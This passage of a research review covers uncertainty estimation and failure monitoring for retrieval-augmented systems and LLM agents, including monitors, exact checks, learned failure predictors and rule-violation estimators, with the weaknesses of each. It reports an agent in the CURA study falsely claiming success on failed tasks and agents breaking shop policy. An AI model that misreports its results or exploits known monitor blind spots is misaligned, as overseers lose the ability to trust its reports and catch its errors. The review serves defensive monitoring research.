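4. **Subtract an uncertainty penalty.** The final score is s = P(supported) − βu, where u is the overall uncertainty and β sets how much it counts.
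5. **Answer or abstain.** The system gives the answer only if "supported" is the likeliest label and s reaches a threshold.

With invented numbers, the scores for the claim about 60 days might look like this:

| Passage | Supports | Refutes | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing returns | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Electronics returns | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Shipping times | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

A rule that uses only the strongest support finds 0.80 and allows the refund. Averaging over passages gives 0.29, 0.22 and 0.49, so a page about shipping obscures the contradiction. SURE-RAG keeps both the strong support and the strong refutation. If its classifier gives "supported" a probability of 0.60, with u = 0.5 and β = 0.4, the score is 0.60 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.40. With a threshold of 0.50, the system abstains because the score is too low.

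Qiu and colleagues tested the method on 4,026 examples built from HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from more than one passage. They kept all the evidence in some examples and removed a necessary fact from others. Other examples had passages that were irrelevant, or on topic but unhelpful. In the rest, they changed the answer so that the passages contradicted it. The results below are macro-F1 scores, which average the F1 scores for the three labels. F1 is high only if a method finds most cases of a label and is usually right when it assigns that label.

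| Method | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| SURE-RAG, calibrated | 0.91 |
| DeBERTa reading all passages at once | 0.89 |
| SURE-RAG without retrieval scores | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.73 |
| DeBERTa scores averaged over passages | 0.65 |

The third row is probably the best guide to live use. The benchmark's retrieval scores came from how the team built the examples, so they may have revealed the label. Replacing them with BM25 scores also gave a macro-F1 of about 0.83. Qiu and colleagues point out that this is still far better than averaging, but it is worse than DeBERTa reading all the passages at once. Removing the coverage, conflict or disagreement measures one at a time hardly changed the result. SURE-RAG does record which passage supported or contradicted the answer, which could help an employee investigating an alarm.

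Every answer in this test was short enough to count as one claim, so the test didn't evaluate the splitting step. The method also transferred badly to HaluBench, which has longer, more natural answers. The method's F1 for detecting unsafe answers there was 0.33, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4o. A shop would have to train the checker on its own replies or use a judge model.

Abstaining helped most when the system answered only a small share of the questions. When it answered the 30% with the highest scores, 16% of its answers lacked support, compared with 26% for averaging. When it answered 70%, the advantage disappeared and more than half the answers lacked support. The result at 70% is weak evidence about the method, because only about a third of the test answers seem to have had full support.

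### When the documents contradict the answer

Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, found that a model's uncertainty generally doesn't rise when a document contradicts its answer, so a pipeline may still need a separate checker. They asked Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B factual questions with and without documents and computed seven uncertainty scores, including semantic entropy.

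Adding any document tended to lower the scores. For Llama 2 on the PopQA dataset, the average negative log-probability of sampled answers was 1.29 without documents, 0.34 with the right document and 1.11 with an irrelevant one. The researchers then defined how a good score should behave and checked whether these scores did.

| What happens when documents are added | Uncertainty should | Uncertainty did |
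|---|---|---|
| The answer stays the same, and the documents support it | Fall | Fall |
| The answer stays the same, and the documents contradict it | Rise | Mostly fall |
| The answer changes from wrong to right | Fall | Fall |
| The answer changes from right to wrong | Rise | Mostly fall |
| The answer stays the same, and the documents are irrelevant | Stay level | Vary by model and dataset |

For example, when Llama 2 kept a wrong answer after a BM25 search on PopQA, its semantic entropy fell from 4.16 to 3.55.

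The main test assumed that the documents contradicted every wrong answer, but some may have lacked the relevant fact. The assumption is safer when the researchers supplied the right document by hand. In that case, all seven scores still fell when the model kept its wrong answer, though not by a statistically significant amount. The results of a second version of the test, which used an entailment model to look for contradictions, agreed with those of the first. It is therefore fairly clear that these scores don't rise when the documents contradict the answer, but less clear that the contradiction makes them fall. Both models tested are small and more than two years old, and newer ones may behave differently.

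One consequence is that a threshold chosen on answers without documents will be too lenient once the pipeline adds them. Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi propose multiplying the uncertainty score by a correction:

1.20 − (0.05 × E + 0.05 × R₁ + 0.90 × R₂)

E measures whether the answers written with and without the documents mean the same thing. R₁ measures how well the documents support the answer written without them, and R₂ measures how well they support the final answer. All three lie between 0 and 1. If the answers match and have full support, the multiplier is 1.20 − 1.00 = 0.20. If they match but have no support, it is 1.20 − 0.05 = 1.15, which makes the uncertainty almost six times as high.

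With this correction, the AUROC of Llama 2's semantic entropy rose from 0.67 to 0.76, from 0.73 to 0.80 and from 0.64 to 0.72 on the three datasets. Most of the weight falls on R₂, which comes from a separate fact-checking model. The improvement therefore comes mainly from adding a support check and doesn't show that the model's uncertainty is enough on its own.

### Searching only when the model is unsure

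A pipeline can also use the model's uncertainty to decide whether to search. The idea goes back to FLARE, which Zhengbao Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2023. The model drafts its next sentence, and if any token in the draft has a low probability, the program uses the draft to search for documents and has the model rewrite the sentence.

In *Decide Then Retrieve*, Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026) decide once per question whether to search. The model first answers from memory, and the program searches if the mean negative log-likelihood (NLL) of that answer exceeds a threshold. The thresholds they tried, from 0.001 to 0.01, are very strict, since a mean NLL of 0.01 corresponds to a typical token probability of 99%.

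Searching is worthwhile when the chance of finding the right passages, multiplied by the chance of answering correctly from them, exceeds the chance of answering correctly from memory. If the search finds the right passages 80% of the time and the model then answers correctly 90% of the time, searching gives a 72% chance of success. A model with an 85% chance of answering correctly from memory should therefore skip the search.

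The team tested two Qwen2.5 models on five sets of factual questions and counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched a reference answer.

| System | 7B: questions searched | 7B: correct | 72B: questions searched | 72B: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0% | 22.8% | 0% | 31.9% |
| Always search | 100% | 35.8% | 100% | 38.8% |
| Threshold 0.001 | 92% | 37.9% | 84% | 40.3% |
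| Threshold 0.01 | 84% | 37.8% | 71% | 40.3% |

The system also differs from ordinary retrieval in how it searches, which probably explains most of the gain in accuracy. It runs one search with the question and another with a passage the model has made up, then keeps the documents closest to both. The smaller model gained two points while still searching for 92% of the questions, and skipping more searches added nothing on average. Using uncertainty to decide when to search mainly reduced the number of searches, though on two of the five datasets, skipping more of them also made both models slightly more accurate. For the larger model on trivia, raising the threshold from 0.001 to 0.01 cut searches from 71% to 54% of questions and raised accuracy from 66.2% to 67.2%.

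Asking the model whether it needed to search worked much worse. The 7B model requested a search for 0.1% of the questions, although it could answer fewer than a quarter of them without searching.

The refund assistant shouldn't skip searches on this basis, because a model can have high confidence in a time limit it learned from other shops' policies.

### Answers that take several searches

Some systems search, read the results, reason about them and search again. An irrelevant document retrieved early can misdirect all the later searches. *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi, 2026) compared 14 uncertainty scores on five such systems, all running on Qwen2.5 7B, using 500 questions from each of three datasets.

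Scores based on token probabilities did worst, with an average AUROC of 0.49 for the log-probabilities of sampled answers and 0.58 for semantic entropy. Agreement among ten complete runs reached 0.74, and asking the model whether its answer was true reached 0.77.

The study's own method, R2C, reached 0.82. It also measures agreement between runs, but it disturbs each run on purpose. It picks one of three changes at random:

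- It rewords a search query.
- It tells the model that the documents found so far are unhelpful and has it search again.
- It has the model check its final answer against the documents and continue searching if the answer fails.

R2C's confidence score is the share of altered runs that end with the original answer. The alterations work because they lead to more varied documents, about 25 different ones per question compared with 15 for ordinary repeated runs, so a single misleading page is less likely to determine the answer in every run. R2C needed about three runs to match other methods' results with ten.

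The researchers then had the systems reply "I don't know" when confidence was below 0.9. They counted a decision as right if the system gave a correct answer or withheld a wrong one. R2C made the right decision on 80% of questions on average, compared with 75% for the next-best method.

A useful baseline for these figures is a system that always says "I don't know". According to the accuracy results in the same paper, the systems answered only 28% of the questions correctly, so this baseline would have made the right decision 72% of the time. On MuSiQue, the hardest dataset, the tested systems were right about 13% of the time, so the baseline would have scored 87%, the same as R2C.

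## Which signals show that an agent run is going wrong?

An agent acts on what it finds, so an error in step 3 can spoil every later step and have effects outside the system. But a long run also gives a monitor more evidence than a single reply. If the refund assistant looks up the same order six times, an operator can see that something is wrong before it issues a refund.

### How runs fail

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tests how many failures a monitor can catch from the ordinary record of each step, without calling another language model. Some kinds of failure show up much more clearly in that record than others.

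| Failure | In the refund case | Trace in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Loop | The agent looks up the same order again and again | Repeated tool calls and near-identical text |
| Cascading tool errors | The lookup fails, and the agent calls other tools without the order number | Error flags, delays, an odd sequence of tools |
| Goal drift | The agent starts recommending new headphones | Text that moves away from the customer's request |
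| Corrupted tool result | The lookup returns half a record or someone else's order | Often none in the agent's behaviour, though the result may have the wrong form |
| Invented figure | The agent states a price that no tool returned | None in its behaviour, but the figure matches no tool result |
| Silent early stop | The agent ends after the lookup without replying | An empty last step |

A wrong value that looks normal is even harder to detect. If the order tool returns a purchase date of 14 days ago when the customer bought the headphones 40 days ago, the agent can follow the right policy and still pay the refund. No monitor can detect this from the run alone, because it would need another source for the date.

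### Does the agent report its own failures?

Waiting for the agent to admit a problem works badly. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 361 desktop tasks from the OSWorld benchmark, such as editing spreadsheets and changing settings. The agent failed 71 of them and claimed success in 64 of those failures. It had a command for declaring failure but never used it in about 9,100 calls. In one failed run it wrote "I've been going in circles" and later marked the task as done.

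An agent's stated confidence is a better signal of whether its answer is right than its claim of success, but only at the end of a run. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open-weight models answer hard research questions by searching the web and state their confidence from 0 to 100 at every step. The score from the last step separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through the run, neither stated confidence nor any measure based on token probabilities had an AUROC above 0.60.

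Li and colleagues attribute this mainly to changes of direction. On BrowseComp, one of their benchmarks, agents abandoned a line of search at least once in 87% of runs, and 8.5 times per run on average. Low confidence during an abandoned search does little to predict whether the next attempt will succeed. The correlation between confidence and correctness stayed below 0.15 before the last change of direction, then rose to between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it. Some of that rise may occur simply because the run is closer to its end.

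A late signal can still stop a bad answer from reaching the customer, but it is less useful if the agent has already sent a payment.

### Turning steps into surprise

Dubey's monitor checks for steps that differ from those in healthy runs and doesn't use the agent's assessment of its own work. It trains only on healthy runs, so a team doesn't have to collect examples of every failure first.

The basic version describes each step with 43 numbers, known as a telemetry vector:

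- **Text, 32 numbers.** A fixed formula assigns every three-character fragment, such as "ref" or "efu", to one of 32 slots. Similar wording produces similar numbers, and no language model is necessary.
- **Token uncertainty, 4 numbers.** These summarise the negative log-likelihoods of the tokens, which Dubey calls surprisal.
- **Action, 7 numbers.** These cover the type of action, how long the step took, how much text it produced and whether it returned an error.

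The monitor then predicts the numbers for the next step. It uses an echo-state network, a small network with a memory that it updates after each step:

h(t) = (1 − α) h(t−1) + α tanh(W h(t−1) + V x(t))

Here x(t) is the telemetry for the current step, h is the memory, and α sets how quickly the memory changes. The weights W and V are random and never change. The prediction for the next step is a weighted sum of h(t) and x(t). Training adjusts only the weights in that sum, so it took 1.7 seconds, compared with 68 seconds for an ordinary recurrent network.

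Surprise is the prediction error relative to the usual error in healthy runs. Suppose the network predicts 100 tokens of output, the agent produces 160, and predictions for healthy runs are typically off by 20. The error of 60 is three times the usual size, and squaring that ratio gives 9. The monitor keeps the largest of these squared ratios and averages it over several networks with different random weights. It then converts the result to a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the healthy average.

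### Adding up small surprises

A drifting agent may never take one shocking step. Each step might only be a bit odd, and a threshold high enough to ignore normal variation would miss them all. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, handles this by adding up the evidence. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954. Its rule is:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − k)

The sum starts at zero, and k is an allowance for normal variation. With k = 0.5 and an alarm threshold of 2.5, five slightly unusual steps look like this:

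| Step | z | Calculation | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 + 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, raised to 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0 + 1.1 − 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 0.6 + 1.3 − 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1.4 + 0.9 − 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 1.8 + 1.4 − 0.5 | 2.7 |

The alarm sounds at step 5, although no single z comes close to 2.5. In a healthy run, z averages about zero, so subtracting k keeps lowering the sum. Without the floor at zero, a long healthy stretch would build up a large negative sum, which a later failure would have to offset before triggering an alarm.

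The monitor keeps separate sums for text, token uncertainty and actions, and raises an alarm when the largest exceeds a threshold. If the sums are 0.3, 0.1 and 2.7, averaging them would give 1.03 and hide the problem with the actions. Dubey takes the highest score from each run in a healthy set and sets the threshold so that only a small share of those scores exceed it. Recording and scoring a step takes less than a millisecond.

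Dubey also tested the monitor in a simulator, where it detected 71% of failures with false alarms on 4.4% of healthy runs. The simulator generates the telemetry without a language model, so these results only show that the monitor can find patterns that Dubey designed. In the simulation, most of the gain came from keeping the three sums separate, and an ordinary recurrent network with the same arrangement did better than the echo-state network.

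### Results on recorded agent runs

The data consists of 2,823 runs in 25 datasets. The agents used Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Qwen2.5. The paper describes all the runs as using real tools in one passage but gives the number as 770 in another. Dubey deliberately caused most of the failures, for example by corrupting a tool's result partway through a run.

The detection rates below are ranges over nine collections of real runs, though not every collection contains every failure.

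| Failure | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Loop | 48% to 100% |
| Cascading tool errors | 17% to 100%, and at least 55% in seven of the nine |
| Goal drift | 66% to 86% in four of the five collections that contain it |
| Malformed tool result | 5% to 50% |
| Wrong document | 0% to 20% |

The monitor detects changes in what an agent does well, but it detects bad content poorly. The goal drift here was also abrupt, and none of the monitors of this kind that Dubey tried detected slow drift.

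To detect corrupted content better, Dubey added nine numbers that describe the tool results, such as whether a result resembles the query and whether it contains strange characters. In a pooled test, the best version detected 58% of runs with corrupted content, up from 27%, and did slightly better on the other failures. This method works only if the telemetry includes the tool results.

Removing the token-uncertainty numbers did not change AUROC in the four collections where Dubey tested this. Teams using a closed model that doesn't return log-probabilities could therefore still use the monitor, as long as they keep structured records of tool results.

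### Slow failures are easier to catch

CUSUM needs several steps to build up evidence. Dubey compared the echo-state monitor with Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a single step lies from the average healthy step and ignores earlier steps. The echo-state monitor's detection rate was 9 percentage points higher when the run ended within three steps of the failure's start, and 40 points higher when the run lasted at least nine more steps. Dubey lists this comparison of 1,002 runs with the real results, but a related plot includes a simulated dataset, so some of the runs may be simulated.

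A test on 1,882 runs collected by another team supports the same pattern. Among failures with at least nine steps left, the echo-state monitor detected 51% and the memoryless one 17%. Neither detected any failure that ended within three steps. Because 61% of the failures were that short and only 7% had at least nine steps left, the echo-state monitor detected just 4.8% of all failures with false alarms limited to 5%, about as many as random alarms at that rate would have detected. Its AUROC was 0.745, so it ranked the runs fairly well, but its threshold was unsuitable.

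Kumar and colleagues found something similar with a separate CUSUM monitor for their desktop agent. It adds up signals such as token use, unexpected changes on the screen and phrases like "not working". The monitor detected 42% of failures, typically 31 steps before the end, and falsely flagged 6.6% of successful runs. It detected 61% of failures on tasks involving several applications, where the agent tended to struggle for a long time, but none on media-player and document tasks, where the agent failed quickly and with few warning signs.

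A long run can suggest that something is wrong, so token count is an important baseline. At a similar false-alarm rate, a CUSUM on tokens alone detected 34% of failures, compared with 41% for the full monitor on held-out runs. With only 71 failures, this gap is modest evidence that the extra signals help. Once the runs had finished, the full set of signals was not significantly better than token count alone.

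### New models and unplanned failures

A monitor calibrated on one agent's healthy runs can be useless for another agent. Dubey calibrated the monitor on Qwen2.5 7B and applied it to Llama 3.1 8B, with the same tasks, tools and injected failures. The AUROC was 0.527, close to guessing, and the monitor flagged 75% of healthy runs. After recalibration on healthy Llama runs, the AUROC rose to 0.885, so the failures were detectable but the Qwen baseline was wrong for Llama.

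Kumar and colleagues saw a milder version of this. When they gave their agent a stronger planner, the monitor still had an AUROC of 0.72, but its false-alarm rate tripled. A team should expect to collect a new set of healthy runs whenever it changes the model, the tools or the temperature.

Dubey's monitor performed poorly on natural failures. In 30 runs at a high temperature, with no injected faults, the agents failed 11 times: seven silent early stops, three invented counts and one answer that blended in unsupported material. The monitor caught one of the three invented counts. It tended to rank failed runs as less suspicious than healthy ones, with AUROCs of 0.31 to 0.42. Even after recalibration for the temperature, it raised false alarms on 36% of healthy runs. Eleven failures are too few for a precise estimate, but a live monitor would face this kind of failure, so the results on injected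 faults are probably too optimistic.

A five-line program did much better on the early stops. It checks whether the last step is empty or contains only a tool call, and it found all seven without a false alarm.

### Exact checks

Dubey took the same idea further with three checks that need no healthy baseline and no threshold:

- **Recompute the total.** If the order tool returns items at $45 and $35 and the agent states a refund of $90, the program adds the prices, gets $80 and raises an alarm.
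- **Confirm the required calls.** The shop can require the agent to look up both the order and the returns policy. A run that skips either fails the check.
- **Validate the result's shape.** An order record should have a date and a price. A record without them, or one that ends halfway, fails as soon as it arrives.

Dubey ran the first two checks and the statistical monitor on the same runs, at the normal temperature of 0.2 and at 0.9.

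| Method | Failures caught, 0.2 | False alarms, 0.2 | Failures caught, 0.9 | False alarms, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputed total | 60% | 0 of 63 | 65% | 0 of 38 |
| Total and required calls | 96% | 0 of 63 | 96% | 0 of 38 |
| Statistical monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 | 40% | 6 of 38 |

The comparison favours the checks, because Dubey wrote them after studying failures in the runs at the normal temperature. A fairer test used 120 new runs with the checks unchanged. The recomputed-total check caught 54% of failures, and adding the required-calls check raised this to 93%, with no false alarms on 64 good runs. Seeing none in 64 runs is still consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 5%.

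Without any adjustment, the checks caught all 110 of Llama 3.1 8B's failures. The model completed only ten runs correctly, so the test gives little evidence about false alarms. That evidence is better for the shape check, which flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs. It caught 46% of the runs with corrupted context, nearly always within one step.

Exact checks worked this well because the tasks had a total that a program could recompute and a known list of required calls. A program can also compare the headphones' purchase date with the limit for electronics and block a late refund, regardless of which policy the agent read. Vague complaints and open-ended research tasks have much less that a program can check.

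In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) wrote five rules for a retail agent after looking at its failures. One requires refunds to go to the original payment method or the customer's gift card, and another forbids cancelling an order that is no longer pending. The agent broke at least one rule in 19 of 94 failed runs and in 21 of 265 runs that the benchmark had marked as successful. An agent can therefore complete its task and still break the shop's policy, and rules like these miss most failures with other causes.

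### Failing runs and difficult tasks

A high AUROC for an agent monitor can be misleading if the test mixes easy and hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two coding tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved the easy task nine times and the hard one once. Suppose a predictor ignores the runs and assigns a failure risk of 0.1 to every attempt at the easy task and 0.9 to every attempt at the hard one. Its AUROC over all 20 runs is 0.90, but its scores don't distinguish failed attempts from successful ones at the same task.

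Within-task AUROC measures how well a monitor separates failed from successful attempts at the same task by the same model. In one collection of 80,036 coding runs, predicting failure from each task's failure rate alone gave an ordinary AUROC of 0.945 but a within-task AUROC of exactly 0.5. A monitor that read the steps had a within-task AUROC of 0.52 after two turns and 0.65 after twenty. In another collection, from the stronger Qwen3-Coder-480B, the within-task AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 for the first twenty turns.

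Linear probes on the hidden activations of two open-weight models did not predict whether an attempt would fail, averaging about 0.51 within tasks during the first ten turns. The probes could identify which software project the agent was working on almost perfectly, so they could extract other information from the activations.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also ran Dubey's released monitor on the Qwen3-Coder runs. Its ordinary AUROC was between 0.44 and 0.55 for the first thirty steps and reached only 0.58 to 0.60 later. These scores are the best independent evidence on the monitor, and they are closer to Dubey's weak results on natural failures than to the results on injected ones.

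Failures also seem harder to predict for stronger agents. Across 17 models, the within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. Each figure is imprecise because it rests on an average of about 60 pairs of runs per model, but the downward trend was statistically significant. Strong agents can reach a wrong result without the visible signs of trouble that weak agents may show.

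### Learning from past outcomes

PrefixGuard learns what precedes failure from past runs labeled as successes or failures. For each step, the system extracts the tool, its arguments, the result and other fields, and counts the words and word pairs. A small network sorts the step into one of 16 or 32 event types learned during training. A second network, which has a memory, updates the estimated risk of failure after every event. Neither network calls a language model while the agent runs.

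Researchers also have to turn the outcome of a run into a label for each step. Huang and colleagues choose a horizon, such as three steps, and label a step as dangerous if the run fails within that horizon. With an infinite horizon, they label every step of a failed run as dangerous.

The PrefixGuard tests covered browsing (WebArena), customer service (τ²-Bench), varied office and technical tasks (SkillsBench) and command-line work (TerminalBench). Each threshold was set for a 10% false-alarm rate. Lead is the average share of a failed run remaining at the first alarm, with missed failures counted as zero.

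| Benchmark and horizon | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, 3 steps | 51% | 7% | 4% |
| WebArena, infinite | 66% | 9% | 40% |
| τ²-Bench, 3 steps | 100% | 12% | 17% |
| τ²-Bench, infinite | 88% | 11% | 55% |
| SkillsBench, 3 steps | 74% | 9% | 6% |
| SkillsBench, infinite | 70% | 10% | 56% |
| TerminalBench, 3 steps | 96% | 10% | 22% |
| TerminalBench, infinite | 88% | 11% | 62% |

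Averaged over all tested horizons, detection ranged from 56% to 93%, depending on the benchmark. One older log-monitoring method detected every failure on three of the benchmarks, but raised its alarms with only 4% to 8% of the run left. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, used as an untrained judge of partial runs, ranked dangerous moments about as well as guessing on SkillsBench and only slightly better on TerminalBench.

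PrefixGuard's results are much better than Dubey's, probably in part because it uses labelled failures. But every task in the test data also appeared in the training data, so PrefixGuard could have learned which tasks are hard. That would help explain how it raises alarms with more than half the run left. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured how it performs on new tasks or agents. The order of events mattered less than one might expect, since a network without sequential memory did slightly better on two benchmarks and slightly worse on the other two.

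Huang and colleagues also turn the learned events into a small state diagram, usually with 5 to 32 states, that an employee can follow. In one run, the agent was trying to fix a customer's phone that could not send picture messages. The run first reached a high-risk state in the diagram at step 13 of 20, as the agent repeated the same repairs without changing the phone's network mode. In a successful run of the same task, the agent changed the mode and fixed the phone.

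### A model that audits every step

*AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains a 7-billion-parameter language model to read the run so far after each step and either let it continue or raise an alarm. Each alarm identifies the decisive error, defined as the earliest step where a correction could still have led to success. Identifying that step is more useful to an employee than a risk score, but the method requires a model call at every step.

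The training data contains about 2,300 runs of multi-agent systems working on maths, coding and general tasks. In some successful runs, the researchers inserted an error and let the agents continue. For runs that failed without an inserted error, language-model judges proposed and voted on the step containing the decisive error. The auditor first learned from pairs of partial runs that differ by one step, where only one of the pair contains the decisive error. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for naming a step close to the labelled one.

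On held-out runs, AgentForesight located the exact step of the error in 59.5% of failed runs and raised a false alarm on 2.4% of good ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best of the general-purpose models, located 54.0% but raised a false alarm on 43.2% of good runs, so training helped mostly by reducing false alarms. On a combined score that penalises both missed errors and wrong steps, AgentForesight got 66.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 46.6. The gap was only seven points on the general tasks, which are closest to the shop's. The test errors came from the same process as the training errors, which gives the trained model an advantage.

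Zhang and colleagues then tested the models on Who&When, a set of failed runs from other systems, and report that AgentForesight found the right step 57.7% of the time and GPT-4.1 38.1%. These percentages match 15 out of 26 and 16 out of 42, and the other models' results also fit different totals, so they probably scored each model only on the runs where it raised an alarm. In that case, AgentForesight found about as many errors as GPT-4.1 while raising fewer alarms, which is a smaller advantage than the percentages suggest. Who&When has no successful runs, so it can't be used to measure how many of GPT-4.1's extra alarms would be false in practice.

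General-purpose judges also do worse on unfinished runs. In *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of risky agent behaviour, the best model's average F1 fell from 80 on complete runs to 64 on runs cut off just after the first risky action. A judge tested on finished transcripts may therefore perform much worse as a live monitor.

### Predicting when an agent will break a rule

*ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) estimates the chance that an agent will break a specific safety rule. In the paper's example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on.

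An expert chooses a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether ten minutes have passed. Each combination of answers is a state. The system then counts how often past runs moved from one state to another. If the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next in 31 of those cases, the probability of that move is 31 ÷ 184, or about 17%. This model is a Markov chain, in which the chance of each move depends only on the current state.

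The monitor uses the chain to look ahead. Suppose the stove is on and the robot is away. In this invented example, the robot has a 60% chance of returning and turning the stove off, a 30% chance of staying away for another step, and a 10% chance of exceeding the time limit. If p is the chance of eventually breaking the rule, then

p = 0.10 + 0.30p

so p is about 0.14, and the chance of staying safe is 0.86. With a threshold of 0.90, the monitor intervenes before the robot has broken the rule.

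Wang and Wei tested this on simulated household tasks with GPT-4o-mini, using 30 past runs per task to build each chain. The monitor either stopped the agent or added a warning to its prompt.

| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop below 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop below 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
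| Warn below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting prevented nearly all unsafe runs, but mostly by stopping the agent from finishing anything. The agent completed far more tasks when it was given a warning instead, although a warning only works if the agent heeds it.

Wang and Wei also tried ProbGuard on a driving simulator whose software does not use a language model. At a threshold of 0.3, it warned of violations up to 16 seconds ahead and raised no false alarms in the safe scenarios, but in two of the seven dangerous scenarios it warned less than half a second ahead. At 0.7, it warned up to 39 seconds ahead but also flagged every safe scenario.

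Thirty runs are also far fewer than the 185 to 1,016 needed for even the weaker of two formal guarantees on the estimated risk. Adding more runs cannot fix a poor choice of states. If the shop's states record only whether the agent has read a returns policy, and not which one, the chain will assign the same risk to an agent that read the electronics policy and one that read the clothing policy.

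## Can step scores be combined into the chance that a whole run succeeds?

ProbGuard estimates the chance that an agent will break one particular rule, but a shop would often rather know the chance that the whole refund will come out right. If the agent gives each of its four steps a 90% chance of success and the steps are independent, the chance that all four succeed is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.66. Steps in an agent run are rarely independent, because each one builds on the ones before it.

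### Why multiplying fails

Lin and colleagues use a single coin flip to show that step confidences alone don't determine a run's chance of success. Suppose an agent takes two steps and each succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 0.5 in each step is perfectly calibrated. Multiplying the two confidences gives 0.25. But if both steps succeed on heads and fail on tails, the run succeeds half the time. If step 1 needs heads and step 2 needs tails, the run never succeeds. The step confidences are the same in both cases, so no calculation that uses only them can give the right answer for both.

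For two steps, the missing information is the correlation between their outcomes, ρ:

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If each step succeeds 90% of the time and ρ is 0.5, the second term is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.045. The chance that both succeed is therefore 0.855, compared with 0.81 if the steps were independent. With three or more steps, the success rates and the correlation between every pair aren't enough to calculate the chance that all of them succeed.

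Step outcomes in an agent run are usually positively correlated, because an agent that has looked up the wrong order will probably get the next steps wrong too. The product of the step scores therefore tends to underestimate the chance that the whole run succeeds. Overconfident scores have the opposite effect, which compounds with each step. If every score is 0.95 but the steps succeed 90% of the time, the product over 20 steps is 0.36, three times the 0.12 that the true rates would give.

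When Lin and colleagues had a model answer chains of four unrelated questions, overconfidence was a bigger problem than correlated errors. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers and 0.36 to 0.53 for the multiplied scores. In the one setting where errors were measurably correlated, overconfidence shifted the product by 0.468, while the correlation shifted it by only 0.048. An error on one question is unlikely to cause another when the questions are unrelated, so this test probably understates the correlation in real agent runs.

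### The exact version

There is a correct way to multiply. Each factor has to be the chance that a step succeeds given that every earlier step succeeded:

P(run succeeds) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × …

In the example above, 900 of every 1,000 runs get the first step right and 855 get both right. The chance of getting the second step right after getting the first right is 855 ÷ 900 = 0.95, and 0.9 × 0.95 gives the correct 0.855.

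These conditional chances are hard to estimate because few long runs are free of errors. Suppose a team has labelled every step of 1,000 runs, and the chance of a first error is 5% at each step. Only about 81 runs reach step 50 without an error, and about four of those go wrong there. Four failures are too few to estimate a rate precisely, let alone learn what the failures have in common. The agent's stated confidence can't replace the missing data, because the agent may not have noticed that an earlier step failed. Lin and colleagues suggest that a team with enough labelled runs may do better to fit a model directly to the final outcomes.

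### How strongly steps depend on each other

Lin and colleagues measured the dependence in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as finding an object and putting it somewhere. Qwen3.5 9B attempted 512 episodes and Llama 3.1 8B attempted 416, each with up to 50 steps. ALFWorld includes a planning program that calculates the shortest remaining route to the goal from any position. The researchers counted a step as correct if it didn't make that route longer.

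For Qwen, multiplying the average success rates of the first 20 steps gave a 49% chance of completing them without an error, but the true figure was 62%. Over all 50 steps, the product was 14%, about half the true figure of 27%, even though the success rate used for each step was accurate.

Some of this dependence probably comes from the games themselves, since a hard game makes every step more likely to fail. To remove that effect, the researchers compared repeated attempts at the same game. The correlation between getting a step right and having got all the earlier ones right was 0.035 for Qwen and 0.021 for Llama, and the Llama figure is compatible with zero. Under a stricter definition, which counts a step as correct only if it brings the agent closer to the goal, the correlations were 0.395 for Qwen and 0.265 for Llama. The dependence between steps therefore varies greatly with what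 counts as a correct step.

### When an agent can recover

Both formulas assume that one failed step makes the whole run fail, which is too strict for many agents. If the shop's order lookup times out, the agent can try again and still handle the refund correctly.

One alternative is to count a step as successful if the run can still succeed after it. The steps' conditional chances then multiply to give the run's chance of success, even when the agent makes mistakes it can repair. But nobody can observe whether a step succeeded in this sense while the agent is working, and estimating it is the same problem as estimating whether the run will succeed.

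In ALFWorld, agents often recovered from an error but seldom went on to succeed. After the first error, the remaining route returned to its earlier length in about 60% of episodes, but only 10% of Qwen's episodes with an error and 8% of Llama's ended in success. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps the agents used to undo the error, though the games with errors may also have been harder to begin with. It is also wrong to assume that a run succeeds if no step goes wrong. The published counts imply that about 22% of Qwen's episodes without an error failed, perhaps because the agent wandered without getting further from the goal until its steps ran out.

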